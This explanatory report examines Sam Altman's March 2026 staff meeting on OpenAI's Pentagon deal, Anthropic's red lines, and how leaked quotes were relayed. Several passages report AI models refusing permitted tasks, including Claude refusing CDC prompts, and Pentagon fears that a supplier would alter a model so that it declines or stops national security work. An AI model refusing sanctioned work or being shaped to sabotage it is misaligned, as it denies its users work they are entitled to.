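# Sam Altman's March 2026 staff meeting on who decides how the military uses OpenAI's models

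## What led to the staff meeting of March 3, 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday, February 27, 2026, he announced that OpenAI would put its models on the US Department of Defense's classified networks, which are closed and carry secret information. Pete Hegseth heads the department, better known as the Pentagon. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, though only Congress can officially change the name.

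The following Tuesday, March 3, Altman told a meeting of the company's whole staff that OpenAI does not get to make operational decisions about the military's use of its technology, meaning decisions about particular military actions, such as whether, when and against whom to strike. He gave two examples, "the Iran strike" and "the Venezuela invasion", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, which carried an ABC News report. The Venezuela operation had helped to set off a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and OpenAI's deal came out of that dispute.

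### The contracts of 2025

OpenAI won its main Pentagon contract on June 16, 2025. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists its value as $200 million, of which the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start. The notice describes prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's own announcement (2025) mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, but not warfighting. It added that every use had to fit the company's usage policies.

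A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with the same $200 million ceiling for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who had left over safety issues, was ahead of the other three because Claude was the first of their models to run on classified networks. The military used Claude there through Palantir, a data company with large Pentagon contracts. In mid-February 2026 Claude was still the only one of the four companies' models available on those networks, where the military does its most sensitive work, from weapons testing to communications during live operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

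OpenAI was on the unclassified side. Its custom ChatGPT did not go live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for some three million personnel, until August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Some reports in February had described it as already joining Google's Gemini there.

OpenAI made the deal of February 27 quickly, but its contract with the government was already growing. On February 6, 2026, the two sides signed a document agreeing to an expanded version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), which draws on contract papers the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. A week later, Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, to offer their tools on classified networks without many of the usual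 restrictions.

### The raid in Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. No Americans died. Cuba and Venezuela both said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel.

On February 13 the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid, through Palantir, in a story also carried by the Greek outlet To Vima. Two sources told Axios the same and said the military had used Claude during the active operation, not just in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, though the military had earlier used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's story, the Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic said it could not discuss any specific operation. The claim that Claude played some part therefore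 rests on anonymous sources who spoke to two news outlets, and nobody has publicly established what that part was.

What happened next is in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, and has denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond technical matters. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who negotiated with the AI companies, took the inquiry as a warning. He recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left troops at risk. A refusal is when a model declines a request because of its safety training. Michael told Hegseth about this concern, and described a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders when they realized how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier.

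Michael told this story on a podcast in March, when the Pentagon had good reason to present its break with Anthropic as a matter of troops' safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had also upset officials by lobbying against the administration's AI policies and by having ties to organisations that give heavily to Democrats.

### Anthropic's red lines and the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept a single standard allowing it to use their models for "all lawful purposes" (also phrased as "any lawful use"). Anthropic wanted two exceptions, one for mass domestic surveillance and one for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. The industry calls such exceptions red lines, meaning uses that a company says it will not allow whatever else it agrees to.

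The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about uses of AI that the law might permit. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that the law permitted a good deal of what Anthropic's red lines prohibited. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful model could automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. The Pentagon could use Claude for this under "all lawful purposes", but not under Anthropic's red line.

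The Pentagon objected to a private company setting the rule at all. Outside experts found the dispute odd. In *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026), Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said contractors do not usually tell the Pentagon how it may use what it buys, because the two sides would then have to negotiate uses for every contract. McGinn also acknowledged that AI is new and largely untested, which may be why this dispute went differently.

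On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday evening to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if the company refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply a model on the military's terms. The "supply chain risk" designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. He also wrote that the government had never before applied the supply chain risk label to an American company.

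Amodei refused the Pentagon's request on Thursday, February 26. The Pentagon had sent new contract language, but Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on either exception (Fortune, 2026). "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request", Amodei wrote. Michael responded on X by calling him a liar with a "God complex".

That same evening Altman sent OpenAI's staff a note that seemed to side with Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI had long believed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that humans should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He called these "our main red lines." But Axios obtained the note, and its article *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* also quotes him saying that OpenAI would look for its own classified deal. He wanted a contract covering any use "except those which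 are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". Unlike Anthropic's exceptions, these depended on the law and on where the model runs, and the Pentagon could accept them more easily.

### Friday, February 27

In the morning Altman told CNBC that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act and that he mostly trusted Anthropic.

Later that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic would be labeled a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", according to The American Bazaar. Around the time of the March 3 meeting, a source told ABC that Anthropic had still received no formal notice. Anthropic promised to fight any such designation in court, and a federal judge overturned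 the designation in late August.

That afternoon, just after Trump's order, OpenAI held an all-hands separate from the March 3 meeting. Altman told staff that a deal was emerging and described the controls OpenAI expected to keep, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), which drew on a source in the room and a summary of the meeting. A few hours later, about a day after his note about shared red lines, Altman announced on X that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reached an agreement.

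OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic turned down, but said that other clauses and its own technical controls protected the red lines. xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's standard. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that Anthropic had turned down the same compromise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

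### The strikes on Iran

Hours after the deal, on Saturday, February 28, the United States and Israel began a major air attack on Iran, which the US called Operation Epic Fury. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, many of them children. GZERO Media cites the school as an example of how people now suspect AI when something goes wrong in war, even without evidence that anyone used it.

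The reports again concerned Claude. Trump had launched the attack with the help of the tools he had just banned, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, uses Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. They were describing the command's general use of Claude, and Central Command would not say which systems it was using against Iran. Some later summaries did not make this distinction. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, presented the same list as an account of how the military had planned this attack.

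OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* separately cites two sources who confirmed that the military had used Claude in the weekend's attack and was still using it. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. Claude therefore seems likely to have had some role in the Iran strikes, but nothing public shows whether it helped pick any given target.

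None of these reports describes the military using an OpenAI model in either operation. A serious role in the Iran operation is improbable because OpenAI had signed its classified agreement only hours earlier, and AI experts told the Journal that replacing Claude with OpenAI's or xAI's models would take months. OpenAI's absence from the January raid in Venezuela is a little less certain. It had no model on the classified networks then, but the Journal thought it possible that other AI tools had handled unclassified tasks, and Axios called it unclear whether the military had used any other model. Someone may have used ChatGPT for a minor task, such as summarising a document. On the public evidence, though, the examples Altman chose on March 3, Iran and Venezuela, were operations in which the military had reportedly used a competitor's product.

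### The weekend and the March 2 post

On Saturday, OpenAI defended its deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), arguing that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The company said it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

That night Altman took questions from the public on X. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don’t look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said OpenAI had hurried to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry before it got worse. He called the label on Anthropic "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it.

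In a comment that anticipates the staff meeting, Altman also wrote in that session that he was surprised how many critics would rather trust unelected technology executives than elected officials to decide how AI is used. He said the idea of AI companies acting as if they had "more power than the government" terrified him, and that a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable would terrify him too.

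After the session, on Monday, March 2, Altman posted on X a memo he had written for staff. He wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the agreement on Friday, and that although the company had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, "I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy." He apologized for the haste and for how the deal looked, but did not say that OpenAI had been wrong to sign it. He kept the contract, with new language about domestic surveillance. Nolan (2026) reported the change in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* at 9:06 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, March 3.

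## What did Altman say at the meeting, and how do we know?

In the memo he posted on Monday, March 2, Altman told staff that he would hold an all-hands the next day to answer more questions, Finviz reported. Employees had not had a chance to question him since he announced the deal on Friday night. OpenAI has not released a recording or a transcript of the meeting, so what the public knows comes from leaks. Five news organisations had sources of their own:

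- CNBC reviewed a partial transcript and also spoke to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Times of India's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes it clear to employees at Townhall* summarises CNBC's story and mostly keeps the two sources apart.
- Bloomberg had one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the details were private. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* carries Bloomberg's text.
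- The Wall Street Journal reported what Altman said about the backlash and about NATO. Gizmodo's *Altman Reportedly Tells Staff OpenAI Wants Another Classified Contract*, which quotes the Journal, mentions "transcripts" that several outlets had seen, so the Journal may have had one too.
- ABC News had "a source familiar with the meeting", in the story that The Pulse of NH carried.
- For CNN, Gold, in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, also cited a source familiar with the meeting.

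CNBC's transcript is the best of these sources because witnesses forget exact wording, but only part of CNBC's story came from it. The sentence about Iran and Venezuela came from the transcript, while the remark about Hegseth's authority is a paraphrase that came from the unnamed person.

ABC's source quoted the Iran and Venezuela sentence in the same words as CNBC's transcript. People rarely remember a spoken sentence that exactly, so ABC's source probably had notes, a recording or the same transcript. If both reports relied on the same transcript, they count as one piece of evidence, though a good one.

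OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and pointed CNN to Altman's public statements. The company did not dispute the quotations in either reply. It did correct one remark, about NATO, and so accepted that Altman had made it.

The full transcript and most of the staff's questions remain private. It is also unclear whether Altman brought up Iran and Venezuela in prepared remarks or in reply to someone, and whether anyone objected.

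### Military decisions

Altman told the staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Bloomberg's source. ABC's source reported that he said nearly the same thing.

According to Bloomberg, Altman also said the Pentagon had made clear that it would listen to OpenAI's expertise about how to apply the technology, but that it did not want the company's opinions on whether particular military actions were good or bad ideas.

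CNBC's unnamed source described the same arrangement with more detail on OpenAI's side of it. As The Times of India relays it, the Pentagon respects OpenAI's technical expertise and wants its input on where the models are a good fit. It had also agreed to let OpenAI build and maintain whatever "safety stack" the company thinks appropriate. Safety stack is OpenAI's name for the technical, policy and human controls placed between a model and its users. (How much control the stack gives OpenAI in practice depends on the contract.)

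Altman then illustrated the limit with two real operations. "So maybe you think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was ..." he said. "You don't get to weigh in on that."

Defending a Pentagon contract to sceptical staff, Altman imagined a listener who approved of one operation and disapproved of the other, to make the point that the listener's verdict is irrelevant either way. He did not give his own view of either operation in any of the published quotations.

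According to CNBC's source, Altman also said that operational decisions belong to Secretary Hegseth. No outlet quotes him directly on this, and the paraphrases differ in strength. Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) says Hegseth has "final operational control", while Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) describes operational calls as "solely the domain" of Hegseth. "Solely" would rule out anyone else having a part in a decision, and "final" would not, but both words are the outlets' own, so neither is a sound basis for an argument.

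According to Bloomberg, Altman also suggested that a wish to make such decisions may have been part of the trouble between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Bloomberg does not quote him saying this, and Anthropic had not withdrawn its denial.

### The safety stack and xAI

Altman's case for continuing to work with the government was partly about competition. According to Gold, he told employees that governments should work with labs like OpenAI that enforce safety standards, rather than with companies that have fewer protections. He hoped OpenAI would have "the best models" and that their quality would encourage the government to work with the company, "even if our safety stack annoys them, or put some limits or something else".

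Most outlets ended the quotation at "annoys them", as Business Today did in relaying CNBC. CNN kept the clumsy ending, in which Altman allowed that OpenAI might impose limits on the government as well as irritate it. He put all of this as a hope ("I believe we will hopefully have the best models"). He was describing bargaining power that OpenAI would have only while its models were better than the alternatives, not a right under the contract.

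But he said that "there will be at least one other actor, which I assume will be xAI", and that this company "effectively will say 'We'll do whatever you want.'"

Altman was guessing about a competitor. His words "I assume" and "effectively" show that he made up the quoted line to characterise xAI's attitude and was not repeating something xAI had told the Pentagon. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* fairly presents the remark as a warning that xAI "could" say this. xAI and OpenAI had both accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, so the contrast Altman was drawing must lie mostly in the safeguards each company puts around its models. The evidence that he made this argument is good, whether or not the argument is sound.

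### The rushed deal, the backlash and Anthropic's label

Altman repeated at the meeting that rushing out the deal had been a "mistake", according to Gold. Several outlets report that he also said there that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and The Times of India attributes this quote to the Journal's reporting on the meeting.

The phrase comes from the memo Altman posted the evening before the meeting, though he may well have repeated it there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) quoted it at 2:58 a.m. UTC on March 3, which was still Monday evening in San Francisco. "Shouldn't have rushed" comes from the same memo. Altman had therefore made the admission publicly before the meeting, but readers who saw these phrases in stories about the leak could easily conclude that he had admitted in private what he would not admit in public.

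The remarks about the backlash were new. According to Gizmodo's account of the Journal's report, Altman called the episode "painful" and seemed to regret that OpenAI had looked "not united with the field", by which he presumably meant the other AI companies and researchers who had backed Anthropic.

TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman defends Pentagon deal internally, calls backlash 'really painful'* (2026) gives a fuller version. It quotes Altman calling the backlash "really painful" and the deal "a complex but the right decision with extremely difficult brand consequences", and predicting "very negative PR for us in the short term". The digest does not name its source. The overlap with Gizmodo's quotation suggests that these lines also come from the Journal, but they are less reliable than the quotations from CNBC, Bloomberg, ABC or CNN. If they are accurate, Altman defended the decision itself and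 saw the damage as mainly reputational, which is consistent with Monday's memo.

Altman also said he was still pressing the government to drop Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Bloomberg and CNN both report this from their own sources. The remark is consistent with his earlier public statement that the designation was a bad decision.

### Who is "you", and what is weighing in?

"You don't get to weigh in on that" is ambiguous in two places. "You" could mean OpenAI as a company or the employees listening to Altman. "Weigh in" could mean taking part in a decision or just giving an opinion about it.

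Bloomberg, ABC and CNN all took "you" to mean the company. ABC wrote that "the company" doesn't get to make operational decisions, and Gold wrote that OpenAI can't weigh in. The Times of India's headline says Altman told employees "You do not get to choose how…", but its first sentence says the company has no vote.

Altman may also have been relaying the Pentagon's position. In Bloomberg's text, the line about operational decisions comes directly after what the department had "made clear" to OpenAI. Business Today, drawing on CNBC, also reports Altman as saying that the Pentagon had stated that these decisions are not OpenAI's to make. If he was passing on the Pentagon's message, "you" meant OpenAI as a whole, including Altman. That would make the remark much less domineering than a chief executive telling employees to keep quiet.

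Reading "you" as the company doesn't fit perfectly. People, more than companies, think that a military strike was good, so "maybe you think" sounds as if Altman meant the staff. He probably shifted from the company to its people, as speakers do without a script. The sentence begins with "So", which means that it followed from something. The words just before it might settle the question, but these accounts don't include them.

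The outlets also differ on what OpenAI can't "weigh in" on. CNBC's account, as Business Today and Newser relay it, is about who makes the decision. Bloomberg's source went further, saying the Pentagon does not want the company even to express an opinion on whether an action is a good idea. CNN's account falls somewhere between, with Gold writing that OpenAI can't weigh in on "individual use cases for its technology", such as which specific military operations might be good or bad.

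The example about specific operations shows that CNN used "use cases" in a narrower sense than usual. The term normally means kinds of task, such as translating documents or choosing targets. OpenAI's red lines are limits on kinds of task, so the usual meaning would imply that Altman was giving up the red lines he had spent the weekend defending.

If Altman meant only that OpenAI doesn't decide how the military uses its models, he was describing the normal position of a military supplier, and few people in the defence industry would object. If he also meant that OpenAI's opinion is unwelcome, the company had accepted a narrower role, advising on whether a model can do a job but not on whether anyone should do it.

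The second meaning has somewhat better support. In ordinary English, weighing in means giving an opinion, and someone else may still decide. Bloomberg's paraphrase also supports this reading, and its source seems to have followed the argument, not just the one line. But the restriction Bloomberg describes concerns what the company tells the Pentagon. None of the five outlets reports that Altman told employees to stop speaking publicly about the war or the contract, and some employees had openly criticised the deal on X the day before.

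### The remark about NATO

The Journal also reported that OpenAI was "looking at a contract to deploy on all North Atlantic Treaty Organization classified networks". NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries, so this would have been a large step for a company that had entered classified work only four days earlier.

A company spokeswoman later told the Journal that Altman had misspoken and that the opportunity was for NATO's "unclassified networks". Yim (2026) reported the correction the day of the meeting in the Reuters article *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says*. Reuters' own source also said that OpenAI was considering a contract for unclassified networks. NATO did not immediately respond to Reuters.

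The corrected version is probably right, although the spokeswoman was speaking from OpenAI's side, and quite possibly Reuters' source was too. The correction makes the plan far more modest, because unclassified networks carry an organisation's routine work and OpenAI already had an agreement to supply ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified platform.

The original remark kept circulating anyway. Gizmodo put "Another Classified Contract" in its headline. The Times of India wrote that the move would make OpenAI "a foundational AI provider for the Western military alliance". Tom's Guide wrote of "NATO networks", which was accurate but didn't specify which kind.

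The slip is another reason not to read too much into "you" or "weigh in". Altman was speaking loosely enough to get the central fact about a possible contract wrong. The transcript recorded that error accurately, but its accuracy doesn't show that he chose his words carefully.

### How the headlines changed

ABC's headline stayed close to its source, with Altman saying that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions" on the military's use of its technology. Two days later, ABC News titled a video *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). The small change from "doesn't get to" to "can't" made a lack of permission sound more like a lack of ability.

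Other outlets dropped the word "operational". NDTV ran Bloomberg's text under the headline "OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions". According to a note under the story, NDTV's staff edited nothing except the headline, so its wording may not be Bloomberg's. Other headlines also dropped "decisions" and referred to use in general. One said Altman "admits OpenAI can't control Pentagon's use of AI". TechCentral.ie published *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) on March 6. Jordan News used the headline "OpenAI CEO: We Have No Control Over Pentagon's Use of Our Technologies", as though Altman had said those words.

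The claim in the headlines differed from Altman's. He had said that OpenAI does not choose or judge particular military actions. A company could accept that and still control much about how its product is used, such as which models it supplies and what they will refuse to do. Altman claimed some of that control at the same meeting when he said that OpenAI would build its own safety stack. Those safeguards may turn out to be weak, which would make the headlines right in substance, but that is a judgement about the contract, and Altman did not concede it. The word "admits" is also misleading, because he was defending the arrangement.

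Some later versions changed his words. Jordan News quotes him as telling staff "You don't have the right to voice an opinion on that", which turns the ambiguous "weigh in" into a ban on speech. TechCentral.ie prints "OpenAI employees have nothing to say about military operations" as a quotation and credits Bloomberg and CNBC. The sentence is not in Bloomberg's text, nor in the summaries of CNBC's story by Business Today, Newser and The Times of India. "Have nothing to say about" is a literal translation of the Dutch or German for "have no say in", so the sentence may be a paraphrase that was translated into another language and back, and put in quotation marks along the way.

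IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* said that OpenAI "no longer" has the authority to make operational decisions, and cited "internal memos". The reports from the meeting don't suggest that OpenAI ever had that authority, and Altman made the remark aloud at the meeting, not in a memo. Hvylya used the word "chastise" to describe how Altman spoke to the staff who had raised concerns. The quotation alone can sound that way, but Gizmodo, which was critical of the deal, thought he mostly came across as conciliatory.

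Some accounts also contain factual mistakes. Marketing Edge called the military actions in Altman's example hypothetical, though both had happened. The Iran strikes began three days before the meeting, but at least one summary placed the meeting first, which would make the example a forecast or a leak of war plans. The confusion probably comes from the timing of the deal, which OpenAI announced a few hours before the strikes.

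In his February 27 post announcing the deal, which Goldman quotes, Altman said the Pentagon had "a deep respect for safety". Newser mistakenly reports that he said this about OpenAI.

Tom's Guide credits the Iran and Venezuela sentence to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's text does not contain it. Tom's Guide also reports that Altman told Tuesday's meeting that government agencies could not force a model to perform a task it refuses. This second claim matters more, because such a promise would be one of the firmest limits on the Pentagon that anyone has attributed to Altman. Goldman reported the same promise from the all-hands on Friday, February 27, when Altman told staff that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. He could have repeated it on Tuesday, but neither Bloomberg nor CNN reports that he did, and the most likely explanation is that Tom's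 Guide merged the two meetings. If so, the promise is evidence only of what he expected the Pentagon to accept before there was an agreement.

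## What is an operational decision, and did Anthropic want a say in them?

Altman used "operational decision" to mean a decision about a particular military action, such as whether to strike, when, and against whom. Hegseth, Parnell, Amodei and Altman all used the phrase in early 2026 without defining it, which caused some of the confusion that followed. US military doctrine uses "operational" more narrowly, to refer to the planning of campaigns, a level between national strategy and the tactics of a single engagement. Altman's examples don't fit that meaning, since whether to attack Iran at all is a strategic decision.

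Federal law settles who makes these decisions inside the government. Under Section 162 of Title 10 of the US Code, the chain of command, which doesn't include suppliers, runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commanders of the combatant commands, such as Central Command, unless the president directs otherwise. Altman's reported remark that operational decisions belong to Hegseth is a simplification, because the president can overrule Hegseth and because officers well below Hegseth make many of the decisions about individual targets. When Trump banned Anthropic's products on February 27, he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's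 lawsuit against the Pentagon, reproduces the post in full.

### What a supplier can control

A supplier can still affect what the military does, for example by ruling out whole categories of use, as Anthropic did with mass domestic surveillance. These limits go into a contract before anyone plans an operation, and they may be hard to enforce. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on Pentagon work and could not directly see how the department used Claude. That policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The Washington Times (2026), writing about the raid in Venezuela, cited guidelines against using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance, which appear to come from the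 commercial policy.

A supplier can also shape how its model behaves, and a model may refuse a task that the contract allows. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make Claude usable for the agency's work. A model can refuse a task without anyone at the company knowing what the customer is doing, let alone disapproving of it.

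Intervening in a particular operation is different again, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not do this. *Exclusive / Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) gives an example of a supplier that reportedly did. Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the satellite internet service Starlink, reportedly cut off access to it in the middle of a Ukrainian military operation because he feared the operation would escalate the war.

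These forms of control can have the same effect. A ban on fully autonomous weapons rules out every strike that would use one, and a refusal at the wrong moment could disrupt a mission as badly as a phone call from a chief executive. They differ in whether anyone at the company judges the operation itself. The Pentagon knows about a ban on a category in advance and can plan to use another tool.

That answer works less well at the edges of a category. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior administration official complained of a large grey area around Anthropic's two exceptions. The official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The objection is reasonable, because somebody has to decide whether a given intelligence task counts as "mass" surveillance.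 If the supplier decides, a limit on categories starts to become a say over operations.

### From the Pentagon to Altman

The Pentagon used the phrase "operational decisions" before Altman did. According to Axios, Hegseth told Amodei at their February 24 meeting that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual use cases. Two days later, in the public post asking Anthropic to accept "all lawful purposes", Parnell wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

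The disputed terms were Anthropic's two exceptions, so Parnell was already applying the phrase to categories of use. Hegseth went further on February 27, writing that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Michael gave the fullest version of this argument on March 2, in a four-page memo that became the Pentagon's justification for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He argued that because Anthropic's terms restricted military operations more than the law did, the company was seeking "an operational veto". That definition makes every red line a veto, however general it is and however early the two sides agree on it. It is too broad, because a company that refused to sell to the Pentagon at all would restrict it more than Anthropic's exceptions did, and few people would say that company had a veto over military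 operations.

Anthropic used the phrase in the narrower sense. In a private email to Michael on January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in conducting operations. In his public statement of February 26, he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

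Amodei was more explicit after the formal designation arrived. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on March 5, he wrote that Anthropic had never believed that it or any private company should "be involved in operational decision-making", and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". He presented this as a repeat of what the company had said the previous Friday. But Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published that Friday, has no such line. It restates the two exceptions and adds that, to the company's knowledge, they had not affected "a single government mission". The nearest wording is in Thursday's statement, so Amodei probably mixed up the days.

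Altman spoke to his staff between Amodei's two statements. In CNN's paraphrase, he said OpenAI can't weigh in on "individual use cases". Axios had used the same phrase a week earlier to paraphrase Hegseth's warning to Amodei. Journalists chose the words in both cases, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with Altman passing on a message the Pentagon had given to both companies. Amodei added to the confusion over the term in his February 26 statement by calling the two exceptions "use cases", meaning entire kinds of task.

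### Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid

Officials had a specific incident in mind when they accused Anthropic of wanting a say in operations. Soon after the capture of Maduro, someone at Anthropic talked to someone at Palantir about Claude and the raid. The published accounts disagree about what was said:

- An administration official told Axios on February 13 that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the question suggested "they might not approve if it was".
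- Two days later a senior official told Axios that one executive had put the question to another, in a way that implied disapproval because "there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot".
- The Wall Street Journal's sources described a more neutral question. An Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed the model, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.
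- Albergotti places the exchange in a regular check-in between the two companies. The Palantir executive "gathered" from it that Anthropic disapproved, and reported it to the Pentagon.

A Pentagon official told Fox News that the Palantir executive had passed the exchange on because the way Anthropic raised the question alarmed him.

Anthropic denied all of this and called Albergotti's account "false". But it made an exception for "routine discussions on strictly technical matters", so the denial does not rule out a conversation. A technical question about how Claude had performed in Caracas would be consistent with both the denial and the Journal's version.

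The claim that Anthropic's employee disapproved is the weakest part of the story, because none of these accounts quotes the employee expressing disapproval. A Palantir executive formed that impression and relayed it to the Pentagon, and officials then relayed it to reporters, mostly anonymously and during a contract fight. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to ask. It had told Axios that it worked closely with partners to make sure customers followed its policies, and because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, asking a partner was one of the few ways to check. A source familiar with the discussions said the company was confident that the military had complied in every case.

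The lawsuit produced a little more evidence. In the March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", and that the company's existing terms clearly permitted that use. In a later declaration, he traced the claim to a comment by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California does not name the operation, but the description matches the exchange with Palantir. The Pentagon's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, law or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. The Pentagon did not dispute that Amodei had told it, before it punished the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

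### The fear of a question at the wrong moment

Defense officials told Axios that their dealings with Anthropic had left them concerned that it might raise questions about the use of its technology "at critical junctures". Anthropic denied that it would. Planners who spoke to Albergotti feared that they would come to rely on a company like Palantir, then learn during an operation that they could no longer use its product because of a requirement imposed further down the supply chain.

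Michael turned this into a claim about sabotage. In a March 17 declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said in an April filing to a second court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them. Michael's March 24 declaration had already dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and dealt only with the risk in future updates to the model.

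That later argument did better in one court. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in September that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform certain national security work. But this fear is about how a model behaves when the Pentagon receives it. A company could build an unhelpful model without knowing anything about specific operations or wanting to judge them.

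### Was Altman right about Anthropic?

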